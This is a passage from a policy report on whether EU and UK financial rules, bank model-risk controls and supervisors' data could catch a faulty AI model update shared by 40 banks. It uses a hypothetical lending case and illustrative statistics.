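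But the registers identify suppliers and types of service, and one developer may sell several models in many versions. If 40 banks named the same developer, its entry would look the same whether they shared one model or used 40 customised ones. The faulty update would not change the entry either.

Some shared models have no supplier to designate. Developers publish the parameters of many capable models for anyone to download. If 40 banks run the same downloaded model on their own computers, they would all share its flaws, but they may have no contract with its developer to record.

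## What overseers can demand of critical suppliers, and whether a wrong answer counts

Once authorities declare a supplier critical, they can examine it directly instead of going through its customers. The EU's Lead Overseer has strong powers to investigate a supplier but can only recommend changes to its service. In the UK, critical suppliers must follow rules on how they manage risks, changes and incidents. Both regimes mainly address suppliers that fail or come under attack, but parts of their wording could also cover a service that keeps running and gives wrong answers.

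### What the Lead Overseer can do

The Lead Overseer assesses how well a supplier manages the risks it poses to financial firms. Under Article 33 of DORA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the assessment covers the "security, availability, continuity, scalability and quality" of the supplier's services. It also covers how the supplier tests its systems, reports incidents to customers and helps them move their data elsewhere.

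For this work, the Lead Overseer can:

- demand information, including contracts, audit reports and incident reports
- investigate, by examining records and summoning the supplier's representatives to explain them
- inspect premises, including those outside the EU if the supplier consents and the local authority does not object
- recommend changes, for example to the release of updates or the use of subcontractors
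- request reports on what the supplier has done about its recommendations

A supplier that defies a formal demand for information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report on its response to recommendations faces a daily penalty. The penalty can be up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover and can run for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, the maximum would be €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

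The Lead Overseer cannot impose this penalty on a supplier for rejecting a recommendation, but the supplier could lose customers. It has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why not. If it doesn't reply, or its explanation is inadequate, the Lead Overseer normally publishes its name and the nature of the problem. National supervisors tell the supplier's financial customers about the risk, and those firms must take it into account. If a bank does too little, its supervisor can warn it and then, as a last resort, order it to suspend all or part of the service until the supplier has dealt with the risk or, where necessary, to end the contract.

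### What the UK rules require

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2024) has six Fundamental Rules for critical suppliers. Suppliers must act with integrity; act with skill, care and diligence; be prudent; manage risks effectively; organise their affairs responsibly; and be open with regulators. The openness rule applies to everything a supplier sells to financial firms. The other five apply only to "systemic" services, meaning those whose failure could threaten the financial system.

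Suppliers must also meet eight more detailed requirements:

| Requirement | What the supplier must do, among other things |
|---|---|
| Governance | Give the regulators a contact person and assign clear responsibilities |
| Risk management | Identify and monitor risks to its systemic services |
| Supply chain | Manage risks from its own suppliers and take reasonable steps to make essential ones cooperate |
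| Technology and cyber resilience | Test its protective systems regularly |
| Change management | Assess, test and approve every change before making it |
| Mapping | Document the people, technology and suppliers behind each systemic service within 12 months |
| Incident management | Set a maximum tolerable level of disruption and keep a "playbook" for incidents |
| Termination | Plan for the orderly end of a service and the return of customers' data |

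A supplier must test whether it could keep each systemic service within its chosen limit during a severe but plausible disruption. It must rehearse the playbook with a sample of its customers within 12 months of designation and at least every two years after that. It must also assess its own compliance within three months of designation and then once a year, so the first assessments from the four cloud groups designated in July 2026 were due by mid-October.

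After an incident, the supplier must send a first report as soon as practicable, updates when the situation changes, and a final report on the causes and remedies. The reports go to the affected financial firms as well as the regulators. The EU AI Act, by contrast, does not require a developer to send its incident reports to customers.

Regulators can bar a supplier that breaks these rules from serving financial firms, attach conditions to its services or censure it publicly, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). The law firm adds that the regulators have promised "proportionate" oversight but have not made clear what this will mean in practice.

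### An argument in four premises

The argument that these powers reach correlated error has four premises:

1. An AI model is a service of the kind the rules cover.
2. A wrong answer counts as an incident, or at least as a shortfall in the service.
3. Someone would notice the error.
4. The overseer could have the supplier correct the fault, as well as restore a service that has stopped.

To test them, suppose the EU and UK authorities have both declared the developer in the lending case critical, although no specialist AI developer was on either list in early December 2026. Suppose also that the 40 banks treat estimating default risk as a critical function. For comparison, imagine the same model goes offline for six hours on a working day and the banks cannot make new loan decisions until it returns.

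### Is an AI model an ICT service?

DORA covers information and communication technology (ICT) services, which it defines as "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" to users "on an ongoing basis". A model that banks use over the internet every day easily fits this definition.

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has taken a similar view. Its guidance on AI under DORA, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), treats AI systems as a type of network and information system. It classifies the model as software, and therefore as one of the technology assets a financial firm has to protect.

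Two arrangements may fall outside the rules on technology suppliers. If a bank downloads a model once and runs it on its own computers, there may be no ongoing service, though the bank must still manage the model as part of its own technology. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission clarifies definition of ‘ICT services’ under DORA* (2025), the Commission also does not treat a regulated financial service as an ICT service just because it has a technology component. A credit rating agency that used AI to produce its ratings might therefore fall outside these rules. Neither exception applies to the lending case, where a technology company provides the model online.

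Morrison Foerster point out that the UK regime can apply to any kind of service, so the question hardly arises there. Under both regimes, the premise holds for the outage and the faulty update.

### Is a wrong estimate an incident?

An ICT-related incident, as the European Union defines it in Article 3(8) of DORA, has to meet three conditions:

- It is "a single event or a series of linked events" that the financial firm did not plan.
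- It "compromises the security of the network and information systems".
- It harms the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data", or the services that the firm provides.

The six-hour outage should qualify as an ICT-related incident even though nobody attacked the model. DORA defines a cyber-attack as a "malicious ICT-related incident", which implies that incidents can also be accidental.

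In the lending case, the banks did not plan the update, and it arguably harmed their services by making their loan decisions worse. The security condition is harder to meet. DORA uses the definition of "security" in Directive (EU) 2022/2555, the EU's general cybersecurity law. A bank could argue that its systems remained secure because nobody broke in, the software answered every request and all the stored data stayed intact, and that a poor forecast is a business problem rather than a security one.

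The best reply is that a wrong estimate is inaccurate data, so the update damaged the integrity of the banks' data. But *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets the rules for classifying incidents, links integrity to "non-authorised modification of data that has rendered it inaccurate or incomplete". In the lending case, the new version produced wrong estimates from the start, so nobody changed a correct estimate into a wrong one. The update itself was arguably the unauthorised modification, because the banks never approved it, but not if their contracts let the developer update the model without asking.

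The regulation also links authenticity to "the trustworthiness of the source of data", and a model that has become less accurate is in one sense a less trustworthy source. But authenticity usually concerns whether data comes from where it appears to, and these estimates did come from the developer's model.

DORA also gives some support to a reading based on quality, because its definition of digital operational resilience covers the continued provision of financial services "and their quality". This makes it easier to argue that worse loan decisions are an adverse impact on a bank's services. But an incident must also compromise security, so the faulty update counts as one only on a generous reading of DORA.

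### A broader definition of concentration risk

DORA's definition of ICT concentration risk, in Article 3(29), suits the lending case better. It covers dependence on one critical supplier, or several related ones, whose "unavailability, failure or other type of shortfall" could prevent a firm from performing critical functions, cause it "other types of adverse effects, including large losses", or endanger the EU's financial stability.

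The definition lists large losses separately from the inability to perform critical functions, so it appears to cover harm to firms that can still operate, such as forty banks that keep lending at the wrong price. This counts against a narrow reading that would limit "other type of shortfall" to problems similar to unavailability, such as a service that becomes too slow to use.

A concentration risk is not an incident, so recognising one does not require a bank to report anything. The definition of ICT concentration risk also covers only suppliers that the authorities have declared critical, so it excludes a bank's dependence on any other AI developer.

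### The UK definition of an incident

In the UK, a critical supplier has an operational incident if an event "causes serious disruption to the delivery of a systemic third party service". The Prudential Regulation Authority defines disruption to include unavailability, a loss of quality, and "the service not performing as intended as a whole or in part", so the definition covers more than outages. If banks buy a model to estimate default risk and an update halves its estimates for one class of borrowers, the service is not performing as intended, at least in part.

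The developer could dispute this by saying that it sells a general-purpose model and never intended to guarantee accurate default estimates. This would be convincing if the banks had adapted a general chatbot without telling the developer, but much less so if the developer had advertised the model for lending. The developer could also say that the disruption was not "serious" because most estimates were still good. The banks could answer that the definition concerns the service as a whole, so the effects on all 40 of them count.

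An alternative part of the UK definition covers serious harm to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of financial firms' assets, but only assets that the supplier can access because it provides the service. It would apply if the developer's systems had corrupted the banks' customer records, but it doesn't cover the loans that lost value, because the developer has no access to them.

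### Six hours offline and a year of wrong estimates

EU banks have to report only "major" incidents. An incident that affects critical services is major if it meets two of the six thresholds below, or if an intruder gained access that could lead to data losses. The last column assumes that the faulty update counts as an incident and that a bank discovers it after a year.

| Threshold | Six-hour outage | Lending case |
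|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions: for example, over 10% of the service's clients, or over 100,000 | Possible, if enough applicants are waiting | Possible, but only one class of borrowers is affected |
| Reputation: for example, media coverage or repeated complaints | Likely | Unlikely until the error becomes public |
| Time: over 24 hours in total, or over 2 hours of downtime | Met, by downtime | Met, by duration |
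| Geography: an impact in at least two EU countries | Depends on the banks' foreign business | Depends on the banks' foreign business |
| Data: a loss of availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality that harms business aims or compliance | Likely, because estimates are unavailable | Only on a broad reading of integrity or authenticity |
| Cost: over €100,000 | Likely at a large bank | Likely |

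The European Commission's list of relevant costs includes "losses due to forgone revenues" but does not mention bad loans. A bank that charges too little interest has arguably forgone revenue. In the earlier example, each bank lost about €2 million this way, 20 times the €100,000 threshold. Legal advice, customer communications and the staff costs of dealing with the error also count, so a large bank could exceed the threshold even if the undercharged interest does not count.

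Once a bank accepts that the faulty update was an incident, it will therefore probably have to report it as a major one. The definition of an incident is a much bigger obstacle than the thresholds, and it also determines most of the other duties:

| Duty | Six-hour outage | Lending case |
|---|---|---|
| EU bank: use backup systems and restore the service | Yes | No, because nothing has stopped |
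| EU bank: record the incident and address its root cause | Yes | Only if it counts as an incident |
| EU bank: report to its supervisor | Probably | Only if it counts as an incident and the bank discovers it |
| EU bank: hold a review after a major incident disrupts its core activities | Probably | Doubtful, because lending continues |
| UK supplier: report to regulators and affected firms | Yes, if the disruption is serious | Arguably yes, once the supplier knows |
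| UK supplier: keep within its limit on disruption | Yes | Only if the limit covers accuracy |

The UK rules leave each supplier to set an appropriate limit on disruption. A limit such as "no more than four hours offline" would be irrelevant to the lending case. A developer could add a limit on how far default estimates may shift after an update, but the rules do not specifically require one.

### Would anyone notice?

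In the outage, loan officers at 40 banks would see error messages within minutes. The supplier and the regulators would soon know, and nobody would need to prove that something was wrong.

DORA requires banks to have early warning indicators for incidents. The indicators of anomalous behaviour it mentions include patterns of network use, working hours and unknown devices, all of which would look normal in the lending case. BaFin mentions monitoring for model drift, a gradual decline in a model's performance, as a possible measure. This is more relevant to the problem, but the decline would show only after enough borrowers had missed payments.

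The developer could find the fault much sooner. Under the UK rules, a critical supplier must ensure that any change is "appropriately risk-assessed, recorded, tested, verified and approved" before it takes effect. If the developer ran the old and new versions on the same past loans with known outcomes, it could see that the new version underestimated defaults. However, the requirement refers to managing the "resilience" of changes, so the developer could argue that it only has to check that the new version runs reliably.

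Critical suppliers in the UK must also give their customers enough timely information to manage the risks of using a systemic service. This would arguably include notice of an update that could change the model's answers, so that banks could run their own comparisons before relying on the updated model.

In the EU, banks could ask for such safeguards in their contracts. According to DORA's recitals, contracts for critical functions should set "precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets" so that firms can act quickly when a supplier misses them. A bank could include a target for the accuracy of default estimates for each class of borrower. A target for response times would be much easier to check because the bank can measure them every day.

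The Lead Overseer could ask the developer for test results that compare the two versions. DORA gives it the power to ask but no specific duty to, and it may have no reason to ask unless there is a complaint or unexplained losses. The third premise therefore holds for the outage but is doubtful for the faulty update.

### Could an overseer get the fault corrected?

The Lead Overseer can make recommendations on "security and quality requirements or processes", particularly for releasing updates. It could recommend that the developer compare versions before each release, warn customers and keep the old version available. The developer might object that this power concerns measures needed for ICT security, which raises the same difficulty as the definition of an incident.

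The Lead Overseer can avoid that difficulty by using a second power. To reduce the systemic impact of concentration risk, it can recommend changes to the terms on which a supplier provides its services. DORA defines concentration risk to include large losses from a supplier's shortfall, so this power is probably the better legal basis for asking the developer to give banks notice of updates and let them stay on the old version.

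If everyone takes the full time allowed, the formal process takes about seven months from the end of an investigation to the suspension of a service. The Lead Overseer has three months to adopt recommendations, and the supplier then has 60 days to respond. If a bank fails to address the risk, its supervisor must give it notice, and a decision to suspend the service can follow within 60 days. A developer that has seen clear evidence of the fault would probably correct it much sooner, to keep its customers.

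Suspending a service that is running but wrong stops the bad estimates, but it also creates the outage that DORA tries to prevent. Supervisors must consider whether a suspension would endanger the bank's own operations before ordering it, and they can choose to suspend only part of a service. A bank might stop using the model for the affected class of borrowers and keep using it for everyone else.

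UK regulators can act more directly. A critical supplier must respond to and recover from its incidents, and when a service is "not performing as intended", recovery presumably means making it perform as intended again. If the supplier breaks this rule, the regulators can attach conditions to its services, such as a requirement to restore the old version. But if the faulty update does not count as an incident, the regulators would have to rely on more general rules, such as the duty to test changes.

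Neither regime clearly requires the developer to help banks identify the loans they mispriced. DORA requires a bank recovering from an ICT-related incident to check and reconcile its data to ensure the highest level of integrity. If the faulty update qualifies as an incident, the bank may have to recalculate its estimates for existing loans. The bank would then understand its risks more accurately, but it could not raise the interest rate on a fixed-rate loan.

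### If only the cloud companies are critical

Suppose instead that the lists include only the three cloud companies in the lending case, which is closer to the real situation. They could say that they intended to provide access to the model and did so without interruption, so from their point of view the faulty model performed as intended.

The UK rules offer a way to reach the developer indirectly, through the cloud company. They define a "key nth-party provider" as a company in a critical supplier's supply chain that is essential to a systemic service. The developer would arguably qualify if the banks' loan software depends on its model and the cloud company provides that model as part of a systemic service. The cloud company would then have to include the developer in its map of the service and take reasonable steps to ensure that the developer cooperates and gives regulators relevant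 information.

DORA's Lead Overseer can likewise ask a cloud company for information about businesses it has outsourced activities to. It could also recommend that all three cloud companies notify banks before switching to another version of a model. The cloud companies might struggle to comply without the developer's help, particularly if the model runs on the developer's own computers.

### Should overseers leave accuracy to the banks?

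Lawmakers arguably designed these regimes to keep services running and left the accuracy of models to each bank's own controls. DORA's recitals support this view. Recital 12 says that earlier EU laws covered credit risk and other main financial risks but did not fully address operational resilience. Recital 79 describes the danger from critical suppliers in terms of "operational disruptions or major cyber incidents". In the UK, the Bank of England's *SS6/24* (2024), issued jointly with the other financial regulators, tells suppliers to interpret their duties in light of the regime's objective of managing risks from a "failure in, or disruption to" their services.

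This division also has practical reasons. A bank knows its borrowers and chooses how much weight to give a model's estimate. DORA requires members of the teams that examine suppliers to have expertise in technology and operational risk, but it does not require expertise in credit. EIOPA, the EU agency for insurance and pensions, says that oversight of suppliers "complements, rather than replaces" financial firms' own responsibilities.

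BaFin's guidance similarly leaves out, expressly, a model's mathematical method, its data, and how firms develop and validate it. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) interprets the guidance as requiring firms to fully integrate AI into their existing technology controls, although BaFin describes the guidance as non-binding and says it sets no supervisory expectations. A bank that followed the guidance closely would have good controls on the software but would have to look elsewhere for rules on whether the model's estimates are right.

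This is a good reason not to make technology overseers judge every forecast, but a weaker reason not to make them check updates. Both regimes already cover technology management, which includes whether a developer tests new versions, tells customers about them and lets customers return to an old one. An overseer can check these things with little knowledge of credit, and it has more influence over a large developer than most banks do. Leaving the forecasts to the banks is reasonable only if a bank's own controls can detect an error that 39 other banks share.

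## Why checks inside each bank can miss an error that all banks share

Banks have long checked their own models through controls called model risk management. These are the financial rules aimed most directly at wrong outputs, and they apply whether or not the service stays online. But in the lending case, each bank would judge the shared model by its own borrowers and losses, which may show little sign of a fault.

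### How a bank checks a model

A bank first lists the model in an inventory and rates its importance. A model that prices most of the bank's loans gets more scrutiny than one that forecasts how many customers will call.

Before the model goes into use, people who did not build it validate it. They check whether the method suits the purpose and compare the model's estimates with what happened to past borrowers. A manager or committee then approves the model, often with limits, such as using it only for loans under €50,000 or only alongside a loan officer's judgement. After that, the bank monitors the results and repeats the validation when the model or the market changes.

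American regulators call the principle behind this "effective challenge". According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*, the challenge should come from independent people with enough expertise to find faults and enough standing in the bank to be taken seriously.

Validation is harder when a bank buys the model from an outside developer. The bank's validators usually can't inspect the training data or the model's parameters, so they depend more on comparing estimates with outcomes. If the developer updates the model without notice, the bank is using a version that nobody at the bank has approved.

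### US and UK guidance

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued SR 11-7, which became the main American guidance on how banks manage model risk. On 17 April 2026 they and a third bank regulator replaced it with SR 26-2, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 26-2 ties the amount of checking more closely to each bank's size and risks.

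The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is also narrower. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

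The exclusion has an odd result in lending. The guidance covers a decision tree that a bank uses to estimate default risk, but apparently not a generative model that produces the same estimate for the same loan decision.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative AI is still subject to the general risk management expectations for banks. But these expectations leave each bank to work out how to test such a model, a complaint that American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* also makes. The regulators said in April they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

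The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, published in May 2023, took effect a year later and applies to banks that are permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its five principles cover the identification of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly. Its definition covers models with qualitative outputs as well as numerical ones and makes no exception for generative AI. A bank that buys a model should check that it has been validated to the bank's own standards and monitor its performance against the bank's own outcomes.

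A British bank covered by SS1/23 would therefore have a clearer duty to test the shared model than an American bank would. But it may have too few outcomes of its own to reveal the fault.

The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory guidance on model risk management* recognises that models can fail together. It describes sound practice as including an assessment of aggregate risk, which covers "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies" that could affect several models at once. However, this assessment concerns only the models inside one bank. It might reveal that a bank's mortgage and credit card models depend on the same flawed data, but the guidance includes no comparable check for a model that the bank shares with its competitors.

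### What 30 borrowers can reveal

Suppose one of the 40 banks tests the updated model on 600 past loans whose outcomes it knows. If 5% of the loans went to borrowers in the affected class, the sample contains 30 such borrowers. The model estimates a 2% default rate for this group, or 0.6 expected defaults, while the true rate is 4%, or 1.2 expected defaults.

These two cases are very hard to tell apart. The bank would see no defaults at all 55% of the time if the model were right, and 29% of the time with the faulty model. It needs a rule for when to raise an alarm, and a reasonable one is three defaults or more, because a correct model would produce that many only about 2% of the time. With a true default rate of 4%, the chance of an alarm is

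1 − 0.96^30 − (30 × 0.04 × 0.96^29) − (435 × 0.04² × 0.96^28) ≈ 0.12,

where the three subtracted terms are the chances of zero, one and two defaults. The bank therefore misses the fault 88% of the time, even though the true risk is double the estimate.

If several banks pool their samples, they can set the alarm so that a correct model still triggers it only about 2% of the time:

| Banks pooling samples | Affected borrowers | Expected defaults at 2% | Expected defaults at 4% | Alarm set at | Chance of catching the fault |
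|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3 | 12% |
| 10 | 300 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 54% |
| 20 | 600 | 12 | 24 | 20 | 82% |
| 40 | 1,200 | 24 | 48 | 35 | 98% |

Even without pooling their data, the banks could learn a lot by telling each other whether they had an alarm. On average, about five of the 40 banks would have an alarm with the faulty model, compared with about one with a correct model. But a bank that sees only its own result has good reason to attribute three defaults to chance. Even if the model were correct, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of the 40 banks got a false alarm.

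The calculation assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession, defaults would rise at every bank, and the pooled sample could make a good model look faulty. Results from the 60 banks that don't use the model would help to tell a faulty model from the effects of a recession. A large bank may not need to pool its data. If it has 1,200 of these borrowers in its own records, it has the same 98% chance of catching the fault, so the problem is worst for small banks and small classes of borrower.

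A bank could more easily detect the change by comparing the two versions' estimates for the same 30 borrowers, which doesn't depend on defaults. If the old version correctly estimated 4%, the average estimate will fall by half. Since the developer doesn't announce the update, the bank would have to save its old estimates and rerun the same cases regularly. It would also have to look at this class separately, because the average across all 600 loans would barely move. Even then, the bank would know only that the two versions disagree. The new one might be an improvement, and 30 past outcomes are too few to show which is more accurate, though 1,200 would probably be enough.

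### Sound Practice 12

International guidance focuses more on AI that banks buy from others. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board proposed 12 voluntary practices for financial firms in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In Sound Practice 12, the Board asks firms that use third-party AI to manage the risks of poor performance, undisclosed details, bad data, fragile or concentrated supply chains, and interrupted service.

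The draft describes the danger in the lending case quite accurately. The Board warns that suppliers may change the models behind their products "without adequate notice", that a new version may perform worse, and that returning to the old one can be difficult or impossible. It also warns that reliance on common models can lead to correlated behaviour across firms, though its examples, herding and market stress, concern correlation in markets.

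Its measures against concentration mostly suit a supplier that stops working. Firms should:

- record their AI suppliers in inventories and registers
- ask how those suppliers manage their own supply chains, for instance in a severe shortage of hardware or energy
- include concentration in their continuity plans for high-risk uses
- prepare an exit strategy, such as another supplier or a way to do the work manually

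Once a bank in the lending case had heard about the fault, an inventory would show it where it uses the model. The bank would not use its exit strategy, which is meant for "disruption or termination", because the model is still running. Switching to another supplier would correct the estimates only if the new supplier used a different model, and the bank would first need a reason to switch.

Other parts of the draft are more useful. The Board recommends extra testing or benchmarking when a supplier discloses too little, and describes banks whose contracts require suppliers to announce changes. A bank with such a contract would at least know when to compare the old and new versions. The Board also suggests joint exercises with AI suppliers to reduce risks to the whole sector. These exercises could simulate a faulty update as easily as an outage, but the draft does not specify this.

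The Board published its final report on 15 October 2026. *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (Turner, 2026) reports that the revisions added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. Its summary of Practice 12 lists the same concerns as the draft, from performance to business continuity. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes only changes that concern AI agents. For example, the Board now says firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, and it dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". Neither account mentions a new approach to concentration.

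### Do banks spend too little on being different?

In a July 2023 speech, Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made an early version of the argument that checking each firm separately is not enough. He warned that firms might make similar decisions because they relied on the same base model or data source. He said model risk management reduces risk overall but mainly addresses individual firms, and he called for new thinking about risk across the financial system.

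Each bank tests only its own use of a model, but an error that one bank could tolerate may be dangerous when all of them make it. No bank bears all the harm from a shared error, so each spends too little on being different from the others.

Banks mostly test only their own use of a model. The Financial Stability Board mentions some exceptions, including audits that several firms commission together. Its draft also encourages firms to share information on "deteriorating or unusual performance", which could help them connect the five alarms in the lending case. But this advice is voluntary, and it appears in the practice on cyber risk, which a credit validator may never read.

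Whether a tolerable error becomes dangerous depends on its size. In the earlier example, the 40 banks lost €2 million each, or €80 million together, which would not threaten a national banking system. A bigger danger may come when the banks discover the fault and stop lending to the affected class of borrowers. Suppose all 100 banks lend equal amounts to these borrowers. If one bank withdraws, the other 99 can replace its lending by each lending about 1% more. If 40 withdraw, the other 60 would each have to lend 67% more, and they may not have enough capital or be willing to do so.

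Invented numbers can illustrate the claim about costs. Suppose every pair of banks that shares a model adds €100,000 a year in expected losses, because banks that make errors at the same time worsen each other's troubles, and the two banks split this cost equally. A bank that joins 39 others creates 39 new pairs and €3.9 million in expected losses, but bears only €1.95 million of them. If a different model costs €3 million a year more, the bank will choose the shared one, even though the different model would leave the banks as a group €0.9 million better off. Losses to borrowers who can no longer get credit would add to the costs that the bank ignores.

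Banks also have a reason to differ from one another, because a bank that stays healthy while its rivals are in trouble can win their customers and buy their assets cheaply. But governments may weaken this incentive. In a 2007 paper on banks that are "too many to fail", the economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer showed that a government may let a single bank fail but rescue many that fail together. Each bank then has a reason to take the same risks as the others.

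Even if banks spend too little on diversifying their models, they shouldn't necessarily each use a different one. A less accurate alternative could cause larger losses than the shared model, and two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms, notes that AI developers offer safety controls and audit logs that are incompatible with one another's. A bank that adds a second developer may therefore have to rebuild much of its monitoring. Part of banks' reluctance to diversify reflects this expense, which is a real cost to society as well as to the bank.

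### The case for better validation and flexible rules

The main reply to this argument is that good validation reduces errors whether banks share them or not. If better tests raised each bank's chance of catching the fault from 12% to 50%, about 20 of the 40 banks would avoid the bad loans without any coordination. One careful bank could also protect the rest by persuading the developer to correct the model. If one bank's warning were always enough, even the 12% tests would work very well, because the chance that all 40 banks miss the fault is below 1%.

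Validation is worth improving, but one bank's discovery is less likely to spread to the others than this reply suggests. A developer that hears from one bank about three defaults has little reason to withdraw an update, since a correct model would often lead to similar complaints. The banks' tests may also be alike. If all 40 banks check only the average accuracy across their borrowers, they will all overlook the same small class. With a 50% chance of detection, independent tests would protect about 20 banks, while identical tests on the same data would protect either all 40 or none.

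Similar tests are one reason to be careful with detailed rules, because a regulator that prescribes a single method gives every bank the same blind spot. GFMA's own case against prescriptive rules is mainly about cost and fit. In its July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board's draft, it argues that:

- banks should be able to rely on their existing controls if these already achieve the intended result
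- low-risk uses, such as internal productivity tools, should not need the same documentation and validation as decisions that affect customers
- inconsistent expectations between countries create duplicate work for global firms
- supervisors should not turn voluntary practices and case studies into requirements

The last concern is realistic. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors even though they are not binding. Some regulators already share GFMA's view of low-risk uses. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter oversight of them, according to Campbell's *Bowman* (2026). She also chairs the Board committee to which GFMA addressed its response.

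The model in the lending case sets the price of credit, which is plainly a high-risk use, so none of this is a strong objection to testing it. GFMA also concedes much of Gensler's argument. It says banks may lack the bargaining power to get protective terms from AI developers and may find it hard to replace a model. It therefore wants authorities to recognise dependence on a few AI developers as a systemic risk "rather than putting concentration risk management on firms at the individual level".

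Gensler and GFMA differ more on what should happen next. Gensler wanted new policies for the whole system, whereas GFMA sees individual firms' practices as a foundation for evaluating wider risks, including "correlated model failures during periods of market stress". Starting with individual firms makes sense if their records can be combined. But GFMA also wants the Board to present dedicated inventory tools and detailed documentation as examples, not as expected approaches. If each bank records its models in its own way, or leaves out the version number, an authority addressing systemic risk may be unable to tell that 40 banks are using the same model.

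## Can supervisors detect shared errors?

A supervisor sees many banks at once, so it could notice a pattern that each bank would attribute to chance. To do so, it would have to know which banks share a model and compare that model's estimates across them. Most financial authorities now collect data on how widely firms use AI, but few collect data that would reveal a shared error.

### What authorities collect

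In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members on how they monitor AI and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that a large majority of respondents collected data on AI adoption, most often by surveying financial firms. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often. If the developer in the lending case released its faulty update just after an annual survey, the fault would be almost a year old by the next one.

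Only a few respondents collected data on market correlations linked to AI. Some looked for similar price movements or patterns in automated decisions. A few asked firms to rank herding and the use of common models against other AI risks, which gives supervisors the firms' opinions but doesn't measure the risks.

Many more supervisors asked about model risk, such as how firms govern AI models and explain their results. These questions are more closely related to correlated error, but supervisors mostly assess the answers one firm at a time. The Financial Stability Board wants them to develop measures for the whole system.

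### Proxy indicators

The Board wrote that direct indicators of market correlation, such as stress test results or a measure of how AI models interact, were "not currently available". It suggested proxies instead. The table applies these proxies and two of the Board's indicators for model risk to the lending case.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms using each widely used pre-trained model, its features or its training data | That 40 banks share a model | Whether the model's estimates are right |
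| Statistical links between AI adoption and price swings or correlations | Little, because the loans are not traded | An error that stays in loan books |
| How much autonomy AI has in key markets, including credit decisions | How often staff review the model's decisions | Whether staff would recognise a wrong estimate |
| Share of AI models in firms' model inventories | How far banks have adopted AI | Whether the banks use the same model |
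| Trends in supervisors' findings on AI model risk | Whether many banks test their models poorly | A fault that ordinary tests cannot detect |

The number of firms using each model is the most useful of these for finding a shared error. An authority could ask every bank which pre-trained model each of its important AI tools is built on, then count the banks using each model. Many banks should have this information already, since the Board's Sound Practice 12 asks them to keep inventories of their AI suppliers.

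The count could still come out too low. The Financial Stability Board found that when firms modify another company's model, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own. If 15 of the 40 banks had adapted the shared model and reported it as their own, the authority would count only 25 users. A count of models can also miss shared data, which might lead two models with different names to make the same mistake. The Board's 2024 report noted that developers may not disclose their training data, so firms can rely on the same sources without knowing it.

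Even a perfect count of the banks using the model would be 40 both before and after the faulty update, so it would not reveal the fault. A supervisor could use the count to see where a fault could spread, and which banks to call once someone found one.

The UK has some of the best public data on concentration, from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA run every two years. According to the Financial Stability Board, the top three model providers accounted for 44% of all the providers firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. But firms rated only about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material. The figures suggest that firms were converging on the same developers before relying on them for much important work. They don't show which firms used the same model for the same decision.

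Supervisors could come closer to detecting an error by using their own findings. The Board suggests sorting these by type of weakness, including weak "outcomes analysis", the comparison of a model's estimates with what later happened. Supervisors at five banks might each record that defaults had exceeded the estimates. A colleague could connect the five findings if each record named the model and version, but without the model's name they would look unrelated.

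### What ChatGPT outages reveal

Researchers have found a way to measure how much people depend on an AI model without asking them. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) examined trading on US stock exchanges during ChatGPT outages. Cheng's university, SMU in Singapore, says there were eight major outages. Investors do not choose when ChatGPT goes down, so if trading drops whenever it does, some of them were probably using it to decide what to trade. The Financial Stability Board cites the study as an early example of a useful method.

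Trading volume fell during the outages. The drop was larger for companies that had released news just before or during an outage, when investors would have had the most to look up, and for companies with more shares held by institutions that trade frequently. Individual trades moved prices less than usual and returns varied less, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading.

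The study also used the drop in trading volume for each company's shares to estimate how much of that trading relied on AI. Share prices reflected more information about a company in the long run when more of the trading in its shares relied on AI.

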